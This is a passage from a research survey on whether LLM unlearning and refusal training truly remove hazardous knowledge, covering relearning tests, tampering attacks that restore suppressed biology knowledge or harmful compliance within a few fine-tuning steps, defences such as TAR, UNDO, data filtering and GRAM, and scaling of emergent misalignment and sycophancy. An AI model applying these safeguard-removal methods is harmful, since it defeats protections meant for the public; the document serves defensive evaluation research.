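Unlearning can lower a model's score on hazardous questions either by removing the knowledge from the weights or by leaving it there and stopping the model from using it. A multiple-choice test can't distinguish the two, but further training often can, because suppressed knowledge comes back quickly and removed knowledge has to be taught again. Researchers call this a relearning test, and almost every unlearning loss covered so far does badly on it.

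### Removal and suppression

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact meaning. They take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Imagine a second world where the answer is 1949 and the training data reflects that. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights should come out the same in both worlds, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

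I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for billions of weights, so researchers look for traces of the knowledge by training the model some more. In the simplest test, they fine-tune the model on the unlearned facts and count the steps until its score recovers. But this training also teaches the facts, so a quick recovery may only mean that the model learns quickly.

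Deeb and Roger had a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157, which can't be worked out from the 628. Learning the date of one historical event doesn't reveal the date of another, so if the score on the 157 rises, the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

The test mainly used Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. It included only runs that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. The facts came from questions about the dates of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For all three, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining.

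That ratio can overstate recovery because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 70.4%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives (70.4 − 25)/(80 − 25) ≈ 83%, so most of the knowledge still came back.

The result was very different for invented birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so very little can have come back with those two methods. Facts learned in fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. TOFU's facts about invented authors also enter the model through fine-tuning, which is a reason to distrust it as a guide to hazardous knowledge.

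Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew the facts were only hidden. They taught it birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays while freezing the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on the others brought it back to 83%. So the test can detect hidden knowledge even when only some of the birthdays are hidden.

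A low score after retraining still doesn't prove that a method removed the facts. If the method hid each fact in a different way, retraining on 628 of them might not uncover the rest. The test also works only for separate facts. It can't measure the removal of a skill such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with others.

### Tampering as an evaluation

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods. They applied each to Llama 3 8B Instruct to remove hazardous biology knowledge, then tried to recover it with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, meaning changes to the model's weights or activations. The table gives results for the best version of some of the methods. The first three columns show accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

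| Method | After unlearning | After the strongest prompt attack | After the strongest tampering | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise, which makes activations on harmful text resemble noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
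| TAR, which trains against simulated attacks | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 | 0.09 |

The unlearning score is the drop in hazardous knowledge minus the drop in general ability, divided by the largest possible drop in hazardous knowledge. Rerouting lowered the WMDP score by 0.44 and a weighted average of three ability tests by 0.01. The largest possible drop is 0.45, from 0.70 to the guessing level of 0.25, so rerouting's score is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96.

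Rerouting looks nearly perfect until somebody trains the model further. All the fine-tuning in this comparison used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That is too few examples to teach a model much biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model's score could therefore rise from 25% to 46% without the model recovering any biology knowledge. Most of the tampered models in the table scored well above 46%, though.

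Che and colleagues also argue that tampering tests are useful for closed models, whose users can't change the weights. Developers can't try every prompt, so testing with prompts alone may miss the most effective attack. For 64 of the 65 models they trained or downloaded, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. Against secret prompt attacks developed by the UK AI Security Institute, this held for fewer models, 60 of 65. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might recover, though all 65 models derive from Llama 3 8B.

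Prompts alone can get around this training. Determined people have used them to defeat models trained with representation rerouting, and Deeb and Roger cite a study in which hand-written prompts recovered knowledge from an RMU model that had resisted many automated attacks.

### Refusals under tampering

Refusal training doesn't try to remove knowledge, so it should be easier to undo than unlearning. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TamperBench* on 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and persuasiveness.

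For most combinations of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one with the most harmful result, counting it only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The limit matters because a damaged model may comply with every request and still be useless to an attacker. Without the limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

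All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under their worst attack. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with published defences, including circuit breakers. A successor to circuit breakers that uses a contrastive loss scored 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended model. Only TAR lowered the worst-case score noticeably, by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

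Defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still 0.82 or more with every defence they tuned this way. Such a defence may help against careless users or on a service that screens training data, but not against somebody who has downloaded the weights and is willing to try 40 settings.

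Hossain and colleagues also quote a review by Casper and colleagues, according to which papers that propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences survive several hundred. Claims by a method's inventors are therefore weaker evidence than tests by others.

### K-FADE and re-applying an update

K-FADE, the curvature-based method mentioned earlier, tries to unlearn with as little damage as possible to everything else. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, start from the KL divergence between the original and the changed model on the retain set. For a small change δ in the weights, it is approximately

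KL ≈ ½ × δᵀGδ

where G is a curvature matrix that records how sensitive the model's retain-set outputs are to each weight and each pair of weights. Where gradient ascent moves the weights along the gradient g of the forget loss, K-FADE moves them along G⁻¹g. This is the direction that raises the forget loss most for a given amount of KL divergence.

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient is (1, 1), and the retain set is 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second. To raise the forget loss by 0.1, gradient ascent moves both weights by 0.05, which produces a KL divergence of ½ × (100 × 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.126 on the retain set. K-FADE moves the first weight by 0.001 and the second by 0.099, which raises the forget loss by the same amount but produces a KL divergence of 0.005.

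G is far too large to store. For a single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, the corresponding part of G has about 281 trillion entries. K-FADE approximates that part as a product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which together have 34 million entries.

On Zephyr 7B, eight such steps cut WMDP biology accuracy from 64.3% to 30.1% and cybersecurity accuracy from 44.7% to 27.7%, about as much as RMU did. MMLU fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. The KL divergence on 30,000 ordinary instructions was 0.029 per token, compared with 0.053 for RMU, so the model's everyday answers changed less.

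McKinney and colleagues took models unlearned with K-FADE, RMU or ELM and fine-tuned them for 200 steps with eight texts per step. Nearly all the biology score came back for each method. For RMU and ELM, even training on Wikipedia text was enough to restore it. K-FADE was the most resistant to training on Wikipedia text, but training on biology papers, including harmless ones, reversed its unlearning.

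The researchers then tried a cheap repair. The unlearning update is the difference between the unlearned weights and the original ones, and a provider can store it and add it to a fine-tuned model:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

The repair applies the original unlearning update again after a customer fine-tunes the model. If unlearning moved a weight from 2.0 to 1.5 and fine-tuning left it at 2.3, the repair subtracts the same 0.5, giving 1.8. This lowered the biology score again, even for models trained directly on the forget texts, and it worked much better with K-FADE's update than with the other two.

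A company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model could run this repair after every job at almost no cost. The repair does not protect open-weight models, or models trained on a service like Tinker that lets customers download the result, because users can skip it.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tampering attack resistance (TAR) is the best-known attempt to make safeguards survive fine-tuning after someone downloads a model's weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning by gradient ascent or circuit breakers. Each training step then copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, measures how well the safeguard survived, and updates the original model to make the next attack less successful. The attack varies from step to step. A retain term keeps the model's outputs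 and activations on ordinary text close to what they were. The researchers compute the gradient with the shortcut described earlier.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured whether the unlearning survived an attack. When they rewarded high cross-entropy on hazardous text after the attack, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over many possible next tokens, worked better. With that loss, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any step.

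Tamirisa and colleagues tested models trained with TAR against up to 26 attackers, many of them not used in training, and report that the models resist hundreds of fine-tuning steps while keeping their benign abilities. Outside measurements support the first claim but not the second. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, TAR was the only method whose biology score stayed low after tampering, at 36%, but its MT-Bench score of 1.2 means that the model could barely write fluent text. Hossain and colleagues found a large drop in MMLU-Pro accuracy in a different TAR model, one trained for refusals. It is easy to make a model tamper-resistant if it has lost much of its general ability, so these results do not yet show that TAR can make a useful model tamper-resistant.

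### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether training a model to match ideal outputs would keep unlearned abilities from coming back. They trained a small 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a second on only the English text to represent the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English model's output probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models' outputs was close to zero.

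When both models were fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English model. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the English model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. All three had nearly the same outputs before this fine-tuning, and the difference in speed came from the weights that training started from. The same pattern appeared in an arithmetic experiment where the models were meant to forget multiplication and division.

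This is a problem for NPO, SimNPO and other losses on outputs, because such a loss could leave the knowledge in place even if it did exactly what its designers want. It also suggests a remedy, which is to unlearn with any method and then train a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one. The fresh model learns the behaviour without the hidden knowledge. Lee and colleagues tried this after gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which pushes the model's output on forget text towards equal probabilities for all tokens. Relearning was much slower in each case, though the result for RMU on arithmetic was weaker, probably because RMU had removed that ability less cleanly to begin with.

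Training a fresh model costs about as much as pretraining. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by imitation:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a random number of 0.2 produce a new weight of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. A larger α makes the forgotten ability harder to restore by retraining, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. It needed labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a label for every document.

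UNDO's advantage was smaller on a realistic task. With Gemma 2 2B and WMDP, it slowed relearning in every test, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods reached similar trade-offs. The researchers think this is because they repaired the model with too little text, about 0.015% of the size of its pretraining corpus. A large developer wouldn't have that limit. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones to save money, so adding an unlearning step first would cost them little. A researcher on Tinker can't run UNDO as described, because LoRA leaves the original weights, and whatever they contain, in place.

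### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data instead of unlearning it afterward. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filters flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. The strongest filter dropped all flagged documents, 8.4% of the pretraining set. A more careful version passed flagged documents to a small classifier and used less than 1% as much computation as training.

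The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times as much training as methods applied after pretraining withstood. Models trained with circuit breakers, whether or not they had extra training against attacks on activations, quickly lost their protection even when fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models.

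A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and supplied a passage containing each answer. The filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breakers did not, because the rerouting loss disrupts the processing of hazardous text whether the knowledge comes from training or from the prompt. Combining filtering with circuit breakers gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

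Filtering training data probably doesn't work for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that another project's models, trained on data filtered for toxic content, didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. The evidence from their own models is also limited to small ones without instruction training, whose pretraining stopped once the unfiltered version scored 50% on WMDP biology.

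Filtering sensitive subjects out of the training data also withholds that knowledge from legitimate users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, try to avoid this with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward block of a new model. On virology text, the model uses both its general weights and the virology modules. Training always updates the modules but updates the general weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). The virology knowledge therefore collects mostly in the modules, and deleting them removes it. One training run can provide a model with the modules for a biosecurity laboratory and a model without them for everyone else.

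The researchers used a compute ratio to measure how much ability remains. If a model's loss on virology text equals the loss an ordinary model reached 40% of the way through training, its ratio is 0.4. In an experiment with children's stories, the ratio for one deleted topic was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen the topic. Neither is near zero because a model learns most of the same language from stories on other topics. Topics whose modules stayed in place averaged 0.95.

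They then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting modules removed the abilities nearly as well as filtering did. After fine-tuning on 512 passages (about half a million tokens), the models with deleted modules and the filtered models both stayed well below the ordinary model, while a model that had unlearned the same subjects with MaxEnt recovered almost completely.

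This test is much milder than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used about 600 times as many tokens, though on larger models. Roland and colleagues expect that a determined attacker with more data would recover some of the ability even from filtered models. In the main comparison, training a filtered model and then adding each subject as a separate LoRA adapter worked as well as GRAM. GRAM did better than LoRA when several subjects were switched on together, and it beat both LoRA and filtering when half the training data had no labels.

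The results held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and one GRAM run replaced five filtered ones. In absolute terms, though, larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones. Roland and colleagues say that Anthropic hasn't used the method in its production models, and that nobody has yet worked out how to instruction-train a GRAM model.

### Relearning tests and the case for access

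A sceptic could conclude that custom unlearning losses are a poor reason to give researchers more access. A few dozen fine-tuning steps undo the effects of nearly all of them, and the experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that a better loss on outputs wouldn't help. The longest-lasting approaches work during pretraining or rebuild much of the model, and a programmable training API supports neither.

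This objection seems largely right for open-weight models. It is weaker for closed models, where suppression can be useful as long as the provider controls the weights and repairs them after each fine-tuning job. Circuit breakers also protected against passages supplied in the prompt, which filtering couldn't do. Researchers who want to improve either kind of protection still need to write their own losses, which for circuit breakers are computed on activations.

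Nobody could have discovered any of this without training access. RMU's scores looked excellent until researchers fine-tuned the models. Without fine-tuning, it is hard to check a developer's claim to have removed a dangerous ability. The test is also cheap. If each question takes about 100 tokens, the retraining Deeb and Roger used for one unlearned model comes to about 4.5 million training tokens, including two splits of the facts and six learning rates. That costs about $2 at Tinker's price for Qwen3-8B. Even 300 million tokens, the amount in *Deep Ignorance*, would cost about $130.

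Relearning tests support the case for fine-tuning access but not for custom losses, because they use plain cross-entropy. An outsider could run one on a closed model through any supervised fine-tuning endpoint, provided that the service accepts the training texts and the developer says which subjects it has unlearned. If the provider re-applies its unlearning update after every job, as McKinney and colleagues suggest, the outsider couldn't tell from a low score whether the knowledge was gone or the provider had suppressed it again. To find out, the outsider would need the provider to stop re-applying the update.

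## Whether results on open-weight models carry over to frontier models

Most of the experiments described so far used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Frontier models, the most capable current models, are closed and probably far larger. Researchers can run many of their own losses on open-weight models with more than a trillion parameters, so the case for opening closed models depends on whether these open-weight models are an adequate substitute.

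### The case that open-weight models are enough

The best open-weight models are only months behind frontier models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that puts releases from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows daily until the next open release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

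Other measures give similar figures. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that an agent completes half the time. By its estimate that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap opens whenever a frontier lab makes an advance and closes as others copy it, and finds that open models have caught up twice as fast in each new era.

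Researchers can compute any loss on an open-weight model. If an effect depends on how capable a model is, it should show up in open-weight models within months. Outsiders can also check each other's results on open-weight models.

On this view, researchers haven't made full use of the models that are already public. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning experiments are largely limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while Tinker now offers a model with 2.8 trillion.

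### The case that frontier models are different

The lag is longer for some of the abilities that matter most to safety. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an undated comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, so public scores may make open models look better than they are. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

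Equal benchmark scores also don't mean that two models work the same way internally. Cloutier and colleagues say that distilling closed models helps open ones catch up. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, models with nearly identical outputs relearned a lost language at very different speeds. A distilled open-weight model could therefore match a frontier model on benchmarks and still respond differently to unlearning.

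Frontier developers also train their models heavily to reason and act as agents, and protect them with more safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple attacks usually got past the safeguards of a leading open-weight model but not those of Claude. Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, published the study. A loss that blocks most attacks on a weakly protected model may add little to a strongly protected one.

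### Unlearning at different sizes

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, knew of no systematic study of how model size affects unlearning, so they ran one on TOFU with the Qwen2.5 family. They first trained models of each size on TOFU's questions and answers about invented authors. Larger models memorized more, especially word for word. According to the fitted curves, making a model ten times as large multiplies the overlap between its answers and the correct ones by about 1.9 on the original questions, but only 1.3 on reworded ones. These curves can't hold for much larger models, because the overlap score has a maximum of 1 and the word-for-word score was already close to that at 7 billion parameters.

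They then applied SimNPO and their own loss, MASC. After unlearning, small and large models remembered about equally little, but the larger ones kept more utility. This favours the optimistic view, since unlearning seems to do less damage to larger models. But the models learned the facts through fine-tuning, and such facts seem easier to remove than those learned in pretraining. The scores also measure only what the models say, so we can't tell from them whether the knowledge would come back.

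Roland and colleagues tested relearning at several model sizes. When they deleted the virology modules from their GRAM models, the larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology, and they recovered less of the gap after virology fine-tuning. This is encouraging for methods applied during pretraining, but it doesn't predict how losses applied to a finished model will behave.

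### Emergent misalignment at different sizes

Size clearly matters for emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein scored answers from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the copy trained on insecure code scored than the one trained on secure code in each of two runs, for six of the 12 open-weight models:

| Model | Total parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
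| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.35 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | −0.28 (not significant) | 0.28 (not significant) |

Across these 12 models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that this correlation could come from the two largest effects, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or from differences between model families. They also had to use an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

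The model size at which misalignment appears depends on the training data. All 12 tested models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, and the correlation between model size and misalignment rose to 0.90. Chua and others found that Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after medical training, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. After training on insecure code, Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment.

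A researcher who tested a defence on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code would therefore have almost nothing to defend against. This is a reason to test on large models, but they don't have to be closed, since DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are both open-weight.

Frontier models usually have more safety training, which could make them more robust or more fragile. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). But starting alignment didn't predict the gap between copies trained on secure and insecure code (−0.15, not significant). Well-aligned models may lose more alignment from any fine-tuning, which would matter for every loss in this field.

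### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *SEUF* (2024) described how an unlearning loss can fall in such a model without any knowledge being removed, because the router can learn to send the forget text to experts that never held that knowledge.

In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the experts the router chose for retain text before and after unlearning. Their score is the number of experts chosen both times divided by the number chosen at either time. If a token went to experts 1 and 2 before and to experts 2 and 3 afterwards, the score is 1/3. Ordinary unlearning losses cut the average score from 1 to between 0.21 and 0.45 in models with 14 and 30 billion parameters. Someone with the weights could recover some of the supposedly removed knowledge from the bypassed experts.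 GRIP restricts changes to the router that would alter its choices on retain text. It kept the score at 0.94 or higher and cut the measured recovery from 11% to 3%.

In mixture-of-experts models, a single retain weight can fail to balance the forget and retain terms across experts. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, show that each term pushes an expert in proportion to the share of that term's tokens the expert receives. If an expert handles 20% of forget tokens and 1% of retain tokens, and the average gradients per token are equal, then with a retain weight of 1 the forget push is 20 times as strong as the retain push. Raising the weight to 20 would balance this expert, but an expert that handles 20% of both would then get a retain push 20 times as strong as its forget push.

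TRACE gives more weight to the retain tokens that reach neglected experts, and it kept 9% more utility than the best competing method at similar levels of forgetting. On a hosted service, a researcher could pass such weights to the built-in cross-entropy, but a custom loss there has no access to which experts a token reached.

Results on Llama 3 8B or Zephyr 7B, which have no experts, may therefore not apply to the largest open-weight models. An outsider tuning a closed model usually wouldn't know whether it has experts, so they couldn't check for the shortcut.

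Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) applied RMU to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and found sensitive content left in its traces. RMU and NPO also damaged the model's reasoning ability on mathematics and science tests. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for such models as removing the information from both the trace and the answer. A multiple-choice test like WMDP checks only the answer, so even an ideal result on it would be weak evidence that a reasoning model had unlearned the information. Outsiders would need a closed model's raw traces to check it properly.

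Current open-weight models already include large, mixture-of-experts and reasoning models, so researchers can study most of these differences without a closed model. But they can't use open models to reproduce the frontier labs' unpublished safety training, the safeguards around their products, or their lead of at least three months.

### Four experiments on a frontier model

The four designs below are original, but they overlap with questions in Thinking Machines Lab's call for grant proposals about how emergent misalignment and tamper resistance change with scale. In each design, researchers would train open-weight models of several sizes, write down a prediction for the closed model based on the results, and only then train the closed model. Without a written prediction, almost any result could seem to fit the trend.

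Larger models may lose less general ability during unlearning but need fewer examples to relearn the unlearned material. The first part of this hypothesis extends the Qwen2.5 result. The second part is a guess, and the results of Roland and colleagues suggest the opposite for methods used in pretraining.

The facts to unlearn should be harmless, separate from each other and learned in pretraining, like the dates of historical events that Deeb and Roger used. The researchers would run NPO with a retain term on each model until its accuracy on four-option questions about these facts fell to 30%. They would measure the loss of general ability by how many points the model had dropped by then on a test such as MMLU-Pro. They would then run Deeb and Roger's retraining test and count how many examples it takes for accuracy on the held-out facts to recover halfway, which would be to 55% if the original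 accuracy was 80%.

As controls, the original model would get the same retraining, and another copy would unlearn an unrelated set of facts. Every model should get the same number of tuning runs. All should use LoRA, so that differences between training methods don't look like effects of model size.

The number of training steps also matters, because each step on a huge model takes a lot of compute. MASC is one way to reduce that number. It compares the probability of each forget token with those of the model's top few alternatives. In the earlier example, "all" has probability 0.44 and its two closest alternatives have 0.33 and 0.15, so its share is 0.44/0.92 = 0.48. Training lowers this share and stops once it is below a threshold at enough positions. On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, MASC took 88 seconds and SimNPO took 542.

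The experiment requires the access NPO usually needs, plus saved checkpoints. MASC also needs the logprobs of the top alternatives. If the closed model falls within the scatter of the open-weight models around their trend, open-weight models are good enough for studying these losses. If it relearns from a tenth as many examples as predicted, developers should stop treating published relearning results as a guide to their own models.

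Zou and colleagues tested rerouting on single requests and tool calls, but an agent may take hundreds of steps. If rerouting wrongly garbled one harmless step in 1,000, a ten-step task would run cleanly 99% of the time, but a 500-step task would do so only 61% of the time (0.999^500). Rerouting may therefore disrupt long tasks far more than short tests suggest. It may also miss a harmful goal that an attacker has split into harmless-looking steps, because no single step would produce the activations that the loss targets.

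The test would use harmless tasks of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, some on subjects close to the harmful training data, such as defending a network. It would also include harmful tasks in a sealed environment, with one version that states the goal openly and another that splits it into parts. The controls would be the original model, a copy trained with only the retain term, and an activation classifier that interrupts as many harmless tasks as the model being tested does.

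Researchers would measure how many harmless tasks the agent completes and how many harmful goals it reaches. They would also record what it does after a garbled step, since an agent that acts on gibberish could delete the wrong files.

This experiment needs the most access of the four. The provider must either return activations and accept gradients for them, or run the rerouting loss on its own servers with the researchers' data. If Mozilla's estimate is right, closed agents handle tasks less than twice as long as open ones, so testing an open-weight model could probably answer most of the question. Testing a closed model would matter if it recovered from garbled steps and finished harmful tasks where the open-weight models stopped. If rerouted agents completed 1,000-step harmless tasks as often as the originals, that would remove the main objection to using the method in agents.

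Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty against emergent misalignment on models with up to 32 billion parameters. The penalty might work better in the strongest models, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that most affected models learned the coding task before they became misaligned. It could then prevent the misalignment while preserving the model's ability to do the task. But it might also work worse, since a stronger model may need only a small change in its output probabilities to adopt a harmful persona.

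Researchers would train each model on insecure code and on bad medical advice, with several values of λ and at least three random seeds. One set of runs would compute the penalty on the task examples and another on unrelated text. The comparison runs would use secure code, early stopping, or a mix of task data and the original model's own answers to ordinary questions. Training on the mix estimates a forward KL penalty and can be done through a plain supervised endpoint. If it works as well as the explicit penalty, researchers don't need a custom loss for this purpose.

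Researchers could measure misalignment with EMERGE, a benchmark that Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues introduced in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). It scores eight kinds of misaligned behaviour against matched harmless prompts, and separately tracks capability, coherence and refusals. Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, so a penalty could lower the average while leaving one behaviour unchanged. The test should also include questions formatted like the training data, which exposed hidden misalignment in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. Researchers should compare methods at equal task performance, because a method can also keep misalignment low by preventing the model from learning anything.

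The reverse KL version can be run with only samples and logprobs. On Tinker, 5,400 code examples of about 500 tokens each would cost about $90 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The extra forward pass and an equal amount of unrelated text would bring that to about $350 per run, plus sampling. If the best λ is about the same in every large open-weight model and in the closed one, developers can choose it using public models. If the penalty fails only in the closed model, they can't rely on open-weight tests of this defence.

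**4. A preference objective against DPO.** This experiment tests a remedy for likelihood displacement. The rival objective would add a small supervised term to DPO:

loss = DPO loss − μ × log p(better answer)

When μ is zero, the loss is the same as DPO's, so any difference comes from the added term. In the earlier example of displacement, the better answer's logprob fell to −25 and the worse one's to −40. An update that moved them to −18 and −33 would give the same DPO loss, but with μ = 0.01 its total loss would be lower by 0.01 × 7 = 0.07.

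The researchers could measure sycophancy, meaning that the model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They would ask questions with known answers, object without giving a reason, and count how often the model abandons a right answer. They would also count how often it corrects a wrong answer when the user offers a good argument, since training could reduce sycophancy just by making the model stubborn. The supervised term should make the model less sycophantic than DPO alone does, and keep the better answers from losing probability.

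Both objectives would use the same answer pairs, β and number of tuning runs. A third set of runs would use supervised training on only the better answers. With 1,000 questions, a fall in the rate of abandoned answers from 30% to 25% is about 2.5 times the standard error. That would be convincing only if it appeared across several seeds.

This requires the same access as NPO. If the same objective works best on every open-weight model and on the closed one, researchers can compare preference objectives on public models. If the ranking is reversed on the closed model, that would suggest its earlier safety training changes which objective works best. If the difference between objectives is within the variation between seeds on every model, a fixed menu of losses that includes DPO is enough for this trait.

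## What researchers ask for, and the risks of granting it

Most of the experiments proposed above need a custom loss on a closed model, and no developer seems to sell this kind of access. Researchers have asked for deeper access to closed models since at least 2023, but few of their requests mention custom losses, and companies have some good reasons to be wary of allowing them.

### A survey from 2023

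Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed 12 researchers and coded 66 AI safety papers by the kind of model access each used. One of their 19 forms of access is fine-tuning with a loss function the researcher supplies, such as cross-entropy with extra terms that penalize some behaviour. This category also covers freezing parts of a model during training.

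Almost 75% of the 19 alignment papers, presumably 14, fine-tuned a model. Bucknall and Trager chart custom losses separately but give no number for them in the text. Eleven of the alignment papers used models that the researchers or their employers had built, eight used open models, and none used an API. In August 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer custom losses or reinforcement learning to their API customers, and only OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning, on its base GPT-3 models.

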